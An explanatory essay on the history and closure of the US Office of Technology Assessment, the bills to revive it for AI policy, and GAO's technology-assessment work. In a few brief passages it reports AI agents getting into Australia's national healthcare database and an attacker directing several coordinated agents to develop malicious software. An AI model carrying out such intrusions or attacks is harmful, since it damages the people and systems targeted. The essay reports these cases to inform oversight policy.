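# Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment: how legislatures get expert advice on AI

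## What the Office of Technology Assessment did and why Congress closed it

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the United States Congress that studied new technologies for congressional committees. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office practiced technology assessment, which is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, written to inform policy before decisions are made. Some members of Congress now want the office back, chiefly because of AI. On October 29, a bipartisan group announced the latest bill in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

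Legislators must vote on technologies they do not understand, and the people who explain those technologies to them usually have a stake in the outcome. In the 1960s, Congress got most of its technical advice from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees got their advice on a program from the same scientists who had conceived it and would spend its money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created OTA more because it wanted advice independent of the president than because of the era's environmental worries.

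Lobbyists now do much of the work of explaining technology to Congress. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes AI companies offering draft bills to a Congress short of technical knowledge. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran thinks the press has become a weaker source because local newsrooms have lost advertising to Google and Meta, and technology billionaires have reshaped some national outlets. Both writers are campaigning to revive the OTA, but Bartlett made the same complaint about a different group of experts with a stake in the outcome.

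Congress already had two research agencies in 1972. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and committees on all legislative subjects, mostly from material that others have published. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, audits and evaluates federal programs. Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican sponsor of the OTA bill, told the House that GAO did its work "after the fact, after the water is over the dam."

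The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided, and President Nixon signed it on October 13, 1972. The office then had trouble finding space and, according to Kunkle, did not start work in earnest until early 1974. This is why some writers, including Moran, give 1974 as its founding date.

### How an assessment worked

The Technology Assessment Board (the Board), made up of six senators and six representatives split evenly by party, governed OTA. The original bill had given the president four of the seats. Representative Jack Brooks objected that the president would end up running the office, and the House rewrote the bill so that only members of Congress would sit on the Board.

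Under the 1972 Act, only committee chairs, the Board, and OTA's director, in consultation with the Board, could request a study. Chairs could act on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one. Mosher defended the restriction, arguing that the studies would be too large to start just because one person wanted them.

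According to *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's own record of its work, when a request arrived, staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could usefully answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, so a study usually began with interest from both parties.

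For each major study, OTA recruited an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders, choosing people who disagreed. The panel met two or three times, suggested other approaches and criticized drafts. OTA did not push the panel toward consensus and took sole responsibility for the conclusions. OTA staff wrote the report, using data and case studies from contractors. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that contractors wrote several early studies, but congressional staff could not easily absorb them, so OTA staff took over the writing. Outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the Board authorized its release. The committee that had requested the study received the report, every member of Congress got a summary, and OTA then published the report.

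OTA's assessments ended with a set of policy options and the advantages and drawbacks of each, but did not recommend any of them. Blair says OTA made recommendations only in its first assessment and soon saw that as a mistake.

Some people objected to this restraint. Representative George Brown, a Democrat on the Board, wanted OTA to be able to name the best option. Senator Ted Stevens, the Board's Republican vice chairman in 1988, thought the agency already strayed too far into social policy. Richard Sclove, a later critic, argued that the neutral format hid the value judgments involved in framing any such study. Sclove's objection is the hardest to answer because someone has to decide which effects count as drawbacks, and that remains true even when a panel of people who disagree makes the choice visible.

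The best figures on OTA's size come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress appropriated $2 million for the office in fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. In the office's last decade, the law capped permanent staff at 143, but temporary recruits and contractors brought the working total to around 200. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller. A full assessment generally took 18 months to two years, according to press reports, but nobody kept systematic data.

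Committee staff used OTA's reports, according to Blair, and some "devoured" them. Members mostly read the one-page version, which the office called a "Senator-sized summary." Blair's first example of OTA's influence is the Clean Air Act debate of the late 1980s, when both sides of the committees asked OTA staff to model how particular provisions would affect a given state. His second is electricity. Utilities were warning Congress that their industry would collapse under competition, but OTA found that more competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully, which is roughly what happened. Blair ran OTA's energy program and is not a neutral judge of it, but the prediction was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong. OTA also reported on computing and electronic surveillance, which Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, lists alongside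 genetic engineering and lie detectors.

### The fight over who controlled it

OTA was slow to gain its reputation for neutrality. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to settle a dispute before his own health subcommittee. The Board approved it without waiting for the outside advisory council that the Act had set up. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office.

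By 1977 this had gone badly wrong. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which draws on Erica Goldman's archival research for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that appropriators had reduced OTA's funding and that both the founding director, Emilio Daddario, and the Republican vice chair of the Board had stepped down. A columnist in the *New York Times* was accusing Kennedy of seizing control of the office. The next director, Russell Peterson, tried to gain some independence by listing priority topics for OTA to study on its own initiative. Committee chairs on the Board thought the list would compete with their own requests for OTA's limited capacity, and Peterson lasted barely a year.

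Two changes repaired OTA. The Board stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels, which gave politicians less influence over the findings. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, kept OTA focused on what committees asked for and out of partisan quarrels. He also ended the cost overruns, began a yearly survey of committees' needs and served as director for 14 years.

In 1984, OTA published a background paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, which opponents called Star Wars. Ashton Carter, who wrote the paper while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later became secretary of defense, concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on one. Pentagon officials called the paper technically flawed and asked OTA to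 withdraw it. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and after they commended it, OTA refused to withdraw it.

Conservatives rejected that verdict. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defense and that the paper had disclosed sensitive information. Kunkle writes that the secrecy charge did not hold up. Four years later, an OTA program manager told Reppert that the findings had become conventional wisdom and that the missile defense program's own managers would agree with them. Kunkle also writes that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the two further critical assessments of missile defense it published in 1985 and 1988.

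### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, on a platform called the Contract with America that promised to cut committee staff by a third. Congress closed OTA within a year. People who studied or lived through the closure still disagree about the reason.

Moran blames conservative hostility to an independent source of facts, and there is evidence for this. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, described OTA as a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats," and Senator Jesse Helms had called its missile defense work "pernicious and distorted." Granger Morgan, an engineering professor who had defended the office in 1995, told the advocacy group CSRL (2026) that OTA got into trouble partly because of such highly visible studies. OTA's defenders reply that an evenly split Board oversaw every major study, and that CSRL's critics of the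 1984 paper were objecting to an unwelcome answer. Blair, who was there, doubts that missile defense was decisive. In support of Blair's view, the hostility was real but not shared by all Republicans, since Charles Grassley, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde all spoke up for the office or tried to save its work in 1995.

Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that resentment mattered far less than Gingrich's desire to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies, which would give him the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA, at less than one percent of the legislative budget, was the easiest agency to lose. Their strongest evidence is the Heritage Foundation's testimony of April 1995, in which the witness said that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still asked Congress to abolish it.

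OTA's defenders answered the budget argument by offering a cheaper version of the agency. Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which Hyde calculated would cut 50 of 190 jobs and a third of the budget while keeping the function. According to a Senate committee report, the House adopted such a transfer, but according to the CRS history, the amendment did not pass. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, fought the idea, the Senate committee also opposed it, and the final law left it out. Leaders interested mainly in savings could have accepted the transfer, but it would not have let them say they had closed an agency.

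On the House floor, Republican managers argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, said that CRS and GAO "can do the same thing as OTA." Opponents had made this argument in 1972, before the office existed, and a Democratic chairman, Senator Jim Sasser, repeated it in 1979. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that CRS was already busy with members' requests. Another defender, Jon Peha, later pointed out that the National Academies, the country's chief scientific advisory body, usually try to agree on one recommendation, while many members want the options and their costs. In 1970, the director of CRS's predecessor thought the agency could do technology assessment more cheaply, but admitted that it had never had to defend a controversial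 finding in public. Packard argued that other agencies could do OTA's work, but GAO did not begin technology assessments until 2002, which suggests that there was little duplication in 1995.

The complaint about slowness is stronger, and OTA's supporters made it too. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders point to the briefings, testimony and short memoranda that staff supplied during long studies, and Blair adds that the National Academies were probably even slower. Representative Rush Holt argued that many of the reports were still useful a decade later, but this does little to answer the complaint, because Walker had already granted that a late report might have intellectual value.

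The explanation Goldman puts first is that too few members ever used the office. Goldman borrows a test from the policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who hold that expert advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on a choice the legislator faces and arrives in time. Credible advice is technically sound, and legitimate advice comes from a process that the different sides regard as fair. Cash and colleagues found that most efforts to improve one of the three weaken the others. In Goldman's view, OTA's advice became credible and legitimate over a decade but was never salient.

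The phrase "lack of demand" needs qualifying, because Graves and Schuman report that OTA received many more requests than it could accept, and Brown said in 1988 that its products were in very wide use. The requests came from committee chairs, while most other members had no right to ask OTA for anything and little reason to miss it. OTA lost the chairs' support after the 1994 election, when the Democratic chairs lost their posts and a large class of newcomers arrived who, in Blair's words, "didn't know what OTA was." The House did not appoint its six members to the Board. Outsiders protested, but they had no vote in Congress. The American Physical Society's *APS President's Letter Regarding the OTA* (1995), written on behalf of 42,000 physicists, urged Packard to keep the office.

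The timing supports combining this account with the symbolic one. Members had complained of slow reports and duplicated work since the 1970s but kept funding the office until 1995, when the leadership was looking for an agency to close and few of the people in charge had ever depended on this one.

OTA closed on September 29, 1995. The spending law that followed in November gave it $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and the money ran out the next February. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office, its Board and its advisory council remain in the United States Code, with nobody appointed to them. Congress could reopen OTA under its old rules by filling the seats and passing an appropriation.

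## The bills and proposals to bring the office back

Supporters of a new office can seek an appropriation, the yearly act that gives an agency its money, or a bill that changes the rules in the 1972 Act. An appropriation could reopen OTA because the Act is still in force. Neither of the last two bills contains any money, so passing one would improve the office's rules, but the office would still need an appropriation to operate.

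### Paying for the old office

Attempts to restore the office's funding began soon after it closed. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and one of the few scientists in the House, led the early ones. Greenberg, in *Bring Back OTA*, called them futile at the time. During another push in 2010, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* noted that Congress had been giving its technology questions to the National Academies, GAO and CRS, which probably made a separate office easier to do without.

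Supporters came closest in 2019. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, reported that House Democrats had proposed $6 million for OTA in their fiscal 2020 spending bill. The Appropriations Committee approved it by voice vote, but the final law left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) puts much of the blame on a review that Congress had ordered. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which advises on how government bodies are run, conducted the review.

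NAPA reported in October 2019 that legislators lacked good access to scientific advice. It proposed strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a congressional science adviser. At a House science committee hearing that December, described in *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), Michael McCord, who co-wrote the review, said that Congress had never reached a consensus to reinstate OTA and that this had affected the recommendations. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, questioned whether NAPA should have considered the politics. His objection was fair, because Congress had asked what advice it needed and NAPA answered partly that Congress did not seem to want OTA. That answer then helped defeat funding for OTA.

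In a May 2025 letter that no Republican signed, 34 House Democrats asked appropriators for the same $6 million. They said OTA had saved far more than it cost, including over $350 million on computer upgrades at the Social Security Administration and tens of billions from the repeal of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Those figures are weak evidence of OTA's worth because they include the full value of decisions that other people made. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO, according to CSRL's *OTA*. The committee was therefore unlikely to fund a second advisory agency.

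Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* argues that a new Democratic majority could fund the office under existing law. The office could hire from the thousands of experts who lost federal jobs because of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. This would be fast, but it would tie the office to one party from the start. The old OTA began that way and took most of a decade to recover.

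### Changing the rules

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced a bill to amend the 1972 Act in each of the last four Congresses. Every version would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. Fifty-one Democrats and one Republican backed the first, H.R. 4426, according to LegiScan's page on the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). Thirty-two Democrats and no Republicans backed H.R. 6573, according to LegiScan's page on the 2022 version. H.R. 5055 had 11 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics' page on the 2023 version.

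The Senate versions looked more bipartisan. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, joined Democrat Mazie Hirono on the 2019 bill (Rep. Mark Takano, 2019) and Ben Ray Luján on the 2023 bill (Sen. Ben Ray Luján, *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*).

All three House bills went to the Committee on House Administration and stayed there. Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and 2022, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain this. Later bills drew fewer cosponsors just as AI was becoming a major subject in Congress. That may only mean Takano's office put less work into recruiting them, since the 2025 letter drew nearly three times as many signatures as H.R. 5055 had sponsors.

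The biggest change proposed in H.R. 5055, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), would let any committee, any member of either chamber, and the delegates who represent Washington, D.C., and the territories request an assessment. The Board and the director would keep their power to start studies.

Requests from members and committees would go to the Board for review. "The Office" would then decide whether to do the work, could give priority to the subjects the Board judged most important, and would explain its decision to the requester where practical. The 1972 Act defines the office as the Board together with the director, so the bill leaves it unclear who would decide if the Board and the director disagreed.

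The office would also have to complete, as far as practicable, as many assessments each year for members of one party as for members of the other. A two-year study would count the same as a short paper. The bill has no rule for joint requests from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, although these were the usual kind of request at the old OTA.

H.R. 5055 adds a faster way for members to get help when they cannot wait for an assessment. Without Board review, staff could brief members, talk to them informally, send them documents and give technical help with science and technology bills, provided they relied on research and expertise the office already had. They could also share preliminary findings from unfinished studies. OTA's staff had done some of this during long projects, but mainly for committees.

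Members could also ask for "objective policy options" for reaching their own goals. The office would have to publish the findings of every completed analysis, which the 1972 Act allows but does not require. The Act's exceptions for classified and other protected material would remain.

The director could appoint, for limited terms, scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies and research institutions, under any policies the Board set. The office would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid unnecessary duplication.

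The remaining clauses concern the Board. Today the Speaker appoints its House members, and the Senate's president pro tempore, by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party, appoints its senators. Under H.R. 5055 the majority and minority leaders of each chamber would choose them jointly. A Speaker could no longer pick the minority's representatives, but either leader could keep the seats empty by refusing to agree. The bill sets no deadline, which matters because the House left its seats empty in 1995. Once a year the Board would hear proposals from any member of Congress who wished to appear. It would also send appropriators an annual report on the number of requests received and what became of them, which would provide some evidence of demand.

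### The bill of October 2026

Takano's latest version, H.R. 10946, is the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. Its other sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, report on scientific and technological trends "of national importance," and coordinate with GAO and CRS. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups could serve for up to one year. The bill specifies no funding.

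H.R. 5055 had called for speed but set no deadline. A two-week deadline cannot sensibly apply to full assessments, which generally took the old office 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes two tracks, a fast one for emerging problems and a slow one for comprehensive studies. Questions with a deadline could crowd out the comprehensive studies, which have none.

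Obernolte is the first House Republican to back a version of the bill since 2019, when it also had one House Republican supporter. His support makes sense because he is also drafting AI law. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced AI models.

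By early November, H.R. 10946 had been introduced but had not advanced. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Takano would have to reintroduce it under a new number. The three earlier versions each had at least 11 months and never left committee, so this one is very unlikely to pass in the two months left.

### The argument from AI

Conservatives were making the modern case for OTA several years before ChatGPT. In a 2018 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kosar and Graves described funding the office as a matter of Congress's ability to do its job. They warned that legislators who do not understand a technology tend to panic and pass bad laws, citing embarrassing debates about online piracy and encryption. The institute's *Artificial intelligence is on the march. But is government ready?* applied the argument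 to AI and noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, also wanted the office back. Obernolte now similarly argues that better advice would help Congress avoid "unnecessarily hindering innovation."

Progressives worry more that companies will write the rules themselves. In a letter quoted by Rep. Mark Takano (2023), lawmakers warned that gaps in members' expertise gave the corporate sector "an easy opportunity" to become Congress's technical adviser. Moran makes the same case against relying on the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, and Meta spent $26 million. The 34 Democrats wanted $6 million for all of OTA.

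Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists describes one industry draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Kohn also points to recent incidents, including one in which AI agents got into Australia's national healthcare database. A technology assessment office could work out which of those incidents would have met the bill's test and how much a lower threshold would cost developers. At present, members of Congress would probably have to ask someone with a stake in the answer.

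Daniel Correa, who runs the Federation, says AI is changing the assumptions behind policy faster than policymakers can build expertise. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) also presents AI as the reason to revive OTA now. This is a good argument for giving Congress independent advice, but it does not settle what kind of body should provide it, and some of the same people have proposed other kinds.

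### Rival designs

*The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) proposed a new model for scientific expertise in Congress. The Federation of American Scientists, now the revival bill's most active supporter, has also suggested a hub inside GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). Its *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* argued that the need had become more urgent with the end of the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Without that deference, Congress has more reason to settle technical details itself.

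Graves and Schuman, writing for Harvard's Ash Center, compared three options. Congress could give STAA more money and independence, revive OTA with updated rules, or do both and have the two bodies specialize. They preferred the third option, which is the most complete but also the hardest to get appropriators to accept, because they would have to fund two bodies.

In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body created by Congress, released a draft of the most developed alternative, the Tech CONNECT Act. It takes up NAPA's idea of a science adviser. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Speaker and the president pro tempore appoint a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor for a renewable five-year term. They would choose from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA, and the deputy would come from whichever agency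 the adviser did not. NSCEB's fact sheet describes a hub that would direct questions to the right existing office and do its own research only when no other office could.

| | 1972 Act | H.R. 5055 (2023) | Tech CONNECT draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Committee chairs, the Board, the director | Any member or committee, the Board, the director | Any member or committee |
| Who governs | A Board of 12, half from each party | The same Board, chosen jointly by both parties' leaders | One adviser, chosen by the Speaker and the president pro tempore |
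| Who does the work | Staff and contractors | The same, plus experts on leave | Staff, consultants, unpaid volunteers and people lent by executive agencies |
| What comes out | Assessments, which the office may publish | Assessments with findings it must publish, briefings, help with bills, policy options | Teaching, assessments and monthly briefings, with no duty to publish |

The adviser would be cheaper to set up than an OTA but less protected from political retaliation. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution, so a party that controlled just one chamber could do so after an unwelcome report. The old OTA had a two-party Board above it when it survived the Pentagon's attack on its missile defense paper, and the adviser would have no similar body. The draft is also rough, and its 90-day deadline for appointing the first adviser mistakenly refers to the paragraph on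 removal. NSCEB is still looking for sponsors in both chambers for this draft and for a companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), which would write STAA into law.

C-TECH, a proposal from the nonprofit POPVOX, concerns the technology that Congress itself uses. So does the $650,000 fund discussed by Wilson (2026), which is for software trials at eight congressional agencies.

### What opponents say

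The bills never reached a vote, so opponents had little need to argue against them, and few are on record. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, then the science committee's senior Republican, gave the clearest statement of the opposing view at the 2019 hearing. Lucas, who had been in Congress when OTA closed, said many Republicans thought that it duplicated other agencies and "had strayed from its intended purpose" of being unbiased.

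On bias, Graves and Schuman responded to the NAPA review that the evenly split Board had shielded the analysts from attack. H.R. 5055 supports their argument by keeping the Board and balancing the parties' requests, but it can't balance the findings. Foster told the same hearing that missile interceptors of one type "just cannot work for fundamental physics reasons," and complained that people hear this as a partisan point. If Foster is right about the physics, an honest office would say so, and many Republicans would again conclude that it had taken a side.

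A related worry is that unelected experts will steer policy. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* favors a body like OTA but acknowledges the tension, contrasting "aristocratic scientists" with democratic policymakers. Supporters answer that the office would offer options and leave the choice to elected members. H.R. 5055 follows this model when it ties policy options to goals that members set. But the sponsors also accepted less political control in return for speed by letting staff help with bills without Board review. That provision fits the model less well, because an expert can influence a law more by suggesting a definition than by writing a long report.

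Experts on leave from industry raise the opposite concern, that they may favor their employers. According to Transformer, critics already complain that the fellowships placing technologists in Congress too often have links to the tech industry. Kevin Kosar, who co-wrote the R Street study, thinks such fellowships do some good but asks why Congress does not hire the people itself. One reason is that many of the people who best understand AI work for companies whose salaries Congress cannot match. H.R. 5055 would let the Board write rules for experts on leave but would not require it to, and would not bar those experts from working on subjects that affect their employers. The one-year limit in the 2026 bill would not solve this, because a person who expects to return to a company next year has good reason to favor it. Federal restrictions on lobbying by former officials still list OTA, but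 they cover what people do after they leave the office.

Supporters have not said clearly what a revived office would cost. OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money, but Zach Graves, Kosar's co-author, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, so the $6 million request would fund only a small start. Kosar replies that spending on Congress is a tiny share of the federal budget, which is true of all these figures, but he adds that voters think Congress already has too many staff. The bills specify no sum, yet they would let all 541 members and delegates make requests. The old office received more requests than it could accept when only a few dozen committee chairs had that right.

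Weak demand is the hardest objection to answer. Kosar, who wants more expertise in Congress, observes that Congress is free to fund its support agencies more generously but does not seem to want to. There is clearly some demand for help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says congressional staff keep arriving knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. H.R. 5055 directly addresses Erica Goldman's concern, in the Federation of American Scientists essay, that too few members ever used OTA. Graves agrees that a new office must suit a Congress that relies less on committees than it did in the 1990s.

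Wider access could win the office more supporters once it exists, but the votes to create it have to come mostly from members who have never used one. Kosar and Graves noted that by 2018 only a handful of the members who voted to defund OTA were still in Congress. Most of the members who had relied on it had left too.

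## The Government Accountability Office as a substitute

When Ron Packard told the House in 1995 that GAO could do the same work as OTA, GAO had never carried out a technology assessment. It now has a technology assessment team, STAA, with more people than the law allowed on OTA's permanent staff. The argument that a new office would duplicate GAO is therefore much stronger today than it was when Packard spoke.

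### From a pilot project to a permanent team

After OTA closed, Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, but the increase soon faded, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2001 appropriators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators suggested technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. It used its normal audit process and added two meetings, arranged through the National Academies, to hear from 35 outside experts. Appropriators had wanted results by June 2002, but GAO published the report that November.

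For years Congress continued the program but kept it small. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment center, and two bills to write the function into law died in committee. Senate appropriators then told GAO to assess only subjects that the leaders of both chambers supported. GAO got $2.5 million for assessments in fiscal 2008, when Senate appropriators said they had decided against a separate office because of the budget. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year.

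GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team in January 2019, after appropriators encouraged it to create a more prominent office for science and technology. The team began with 49 people. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) put it at 150, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for that year. The number may now be lower, because GAO made the projection before almost 200 people left the agency.

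Comparing those 175 people with OTA's 143 permanent staff overstates GAO's capacity for technology assessment, because STAA also audits federal science programs. Between 2019 and early 2025, STAA published 67 audits, 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page notes called Science & Tech Spotlights.

### How a study gets done

GAO gives first priority to studies mandated by law, then to requests from Congress, and last to studies it starts itself. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) that mandates and requests take up at least 95% of its resources. GAO often starts technology assessments itself so that one report can serve several committees, and those assessments must compete for the remaining 5% or less.

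Members of Congress who don't chair a committee have more access to GAO than they had to OTA. GAO sent its 2023 assessment of fusion energy to four committees and to eight other members who had expressed interest. GAO said that by February 2025 it had responded to every request from Congress on science and technology. But no board of members of Congress approves the studies, and a single official, the comptroller general, runs the agency.

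STAA's staff write the assessments, often with colleagues from other GAO teams. They read the literature, interview people in government, industry and universities, and may hold a meeting of experts. Federal agencies and a mixed group of outside specialists review the draft. GAO applies the quality rules it uses for audits and follows a design handbook it published in 2021 after a year of public review.

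In an audit, GAO compares an agency's work with what a law or standard requires, so it can recommend a correction and check later whether the agency made it. STAA's audits had produced 210 recommendations by early 2025, of which agencies accepted 194 and carried out 94. In a technology assessment, GAO often has no agreed standard to apply, and many of the people who could act work for companies or standards bodies that it does not oversee. GAO therefore offers policy options, as OTA did, and leaves the choice to others.

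### What GAO has written about AI

STAA published its first AI assessment in 2019 and had added seven more by early 2025, on subjects including health care and natural hazard forecasting. Two assessments in 2024 covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They examined how developers train the models and bring them to market. A third assessment of generative AI, in 2025, examined its effects on people and the environment. GAO also studied how 12 federal agencies use generative AI, and in May 2026 it published a framework for assessing AI competitiveness.

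GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of September 2025 covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own. A later two-page GAO note covered malicious uses of generative AI.

Much of GAO's help on AI never appears in a report. In 2023 and 2024 its experts commented on 17 draft bills, many of them about AI, for eight committees and the staff of five members. They once advised a committee's staff for six months while the committee prepared several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. GAO can already answer some questions faster than the two weeks H.R. 10946 would give a revived OTA.

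### One assessment from start to finish

On November 20, 2026, GAO published its latest AI assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*. GAO addressed it to "congressional addressees" and named no requester in the summary, which suggests that GAO started the work itself.

The starting date is unclear. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the project list of a network of parliamentary assessment bodies, gives May 2026, which must be too late because Brown had already listed the project in testimony on April 15. The work therefore took at least seven months. It may have taken well over a year. The report's serial number, 108458, is lower than that of the September 2025 note on AI agents, 108519, so if GAO numbers projects in the order it opens them, this one was under way before that note came out.

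The team reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. It concluded that AI mostly increases the reach, speed and precision of familiar kinds of attack. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords on a large scale. AI also helps defenders search computer code for flaws and sort through large amounts of network data. But defenders have trouble judging the tools they buy, because there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense. Experts also told GAO that regulation was fragmented and that organizations shared too little data.

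GAO grouped 16 policy options under four goals and set out opportunities and considerations for each option.

| Goal | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Close gaps in guidance and practice | 4 | Harmonize security requirements, share more information about threats |
| Fill research gaps | 3 | Expand the environments for testing AI |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Require human approval for consequential actions, keep a predictable fallback system |
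| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Keep up current security skills, add AI expertise |

Some of these options would be real constraints, such as barring autonomous AI from consequential security functions until someone has certified it. But almost all of them concern organizations that defend themselves with AI. None of the 16 covers what AI developers should have to do before releasing a model that could help attackers, which is one of the main things Congress is arguing about. GAO said the list was not exhaustive. It also defined "policymakers" to include legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and companies, so a member of Congress must work out which options need a law.

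### Can assessment keep pace with AI?

Enough time has passed to check the September 2025 note on agents. GAO wrote that agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development and driving, and cited a study in which the best one finished about 30% of software development tasks. Nine months later, according to the cybersecurity assessment, an attacker had several agents working together on malicious software. The agents searched published security research for new techniques, tried them in test environments and reported the results. By November, GAO was describing an emerging trend of agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

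The attack does not strictly prove the note wrong, because software is still a specific purpose. But a legislator who remembered only the 30% figure would have badly underestimated agents by the following summer. GAO typically takes only three months to produce these notes, so writing faster would not have helped much. The figure came from someone else's already published study, and the one outside publication the note recommended was 11 months old.

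The note's warnings have held up much better than its figures. GAO wrote in 2025 that attackers could use agents, that agents could misread a user's goal and that many existing tests were poorly suited to agents. Testing was still a problem in the November 2026 assessment. An assessment can apparently remain a useful guide to what Congress should worry about long after its measurements are out of date. GAO labels the note "subject to revision," and it could replace the figures in a two-page document every few months at little cost.

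Full assessments take longer, though GAO seems to be faster than OTA was. Its biometrics pilot took about a year and its cybersecurity assessment at least seven months, while a typical OTA study took 18 months to two years. Two assessments are limited evidence. Even if GAO is faster, the more recent of the two attacks in the cybersecurity summary was already five months old by publication.

### Does GAO make a new office redundant?

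NAPA's 2019 review did not really settle whether Congress should revive OTA, though it is often treated as if it did. Besides the course it recommended, NAPA considered creating a new agency or only strengthening GAO and CRS. It reasoned in part that Congress had lost much of its capacity to use advice, as committee staff had shrunk by 38% between 1981 and 2015. But panel members said afterwards that they had not evaluated bringing back OTA, because Congress had spent two decades building up GAO instead. McCord, the review's co-author, told the House that it would be incorrect to say NAPA thought a revival "a terrible idea."

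NAPA found gaps in four of the six kinds of support for Congress that it examined: short reports, informal consultation, contact with outside experts, and horizon scanning (looking for technologies that could matter years from now). In a March 2025 reply requested by appropriators, GAO said it had "substantially closed" these gaps.

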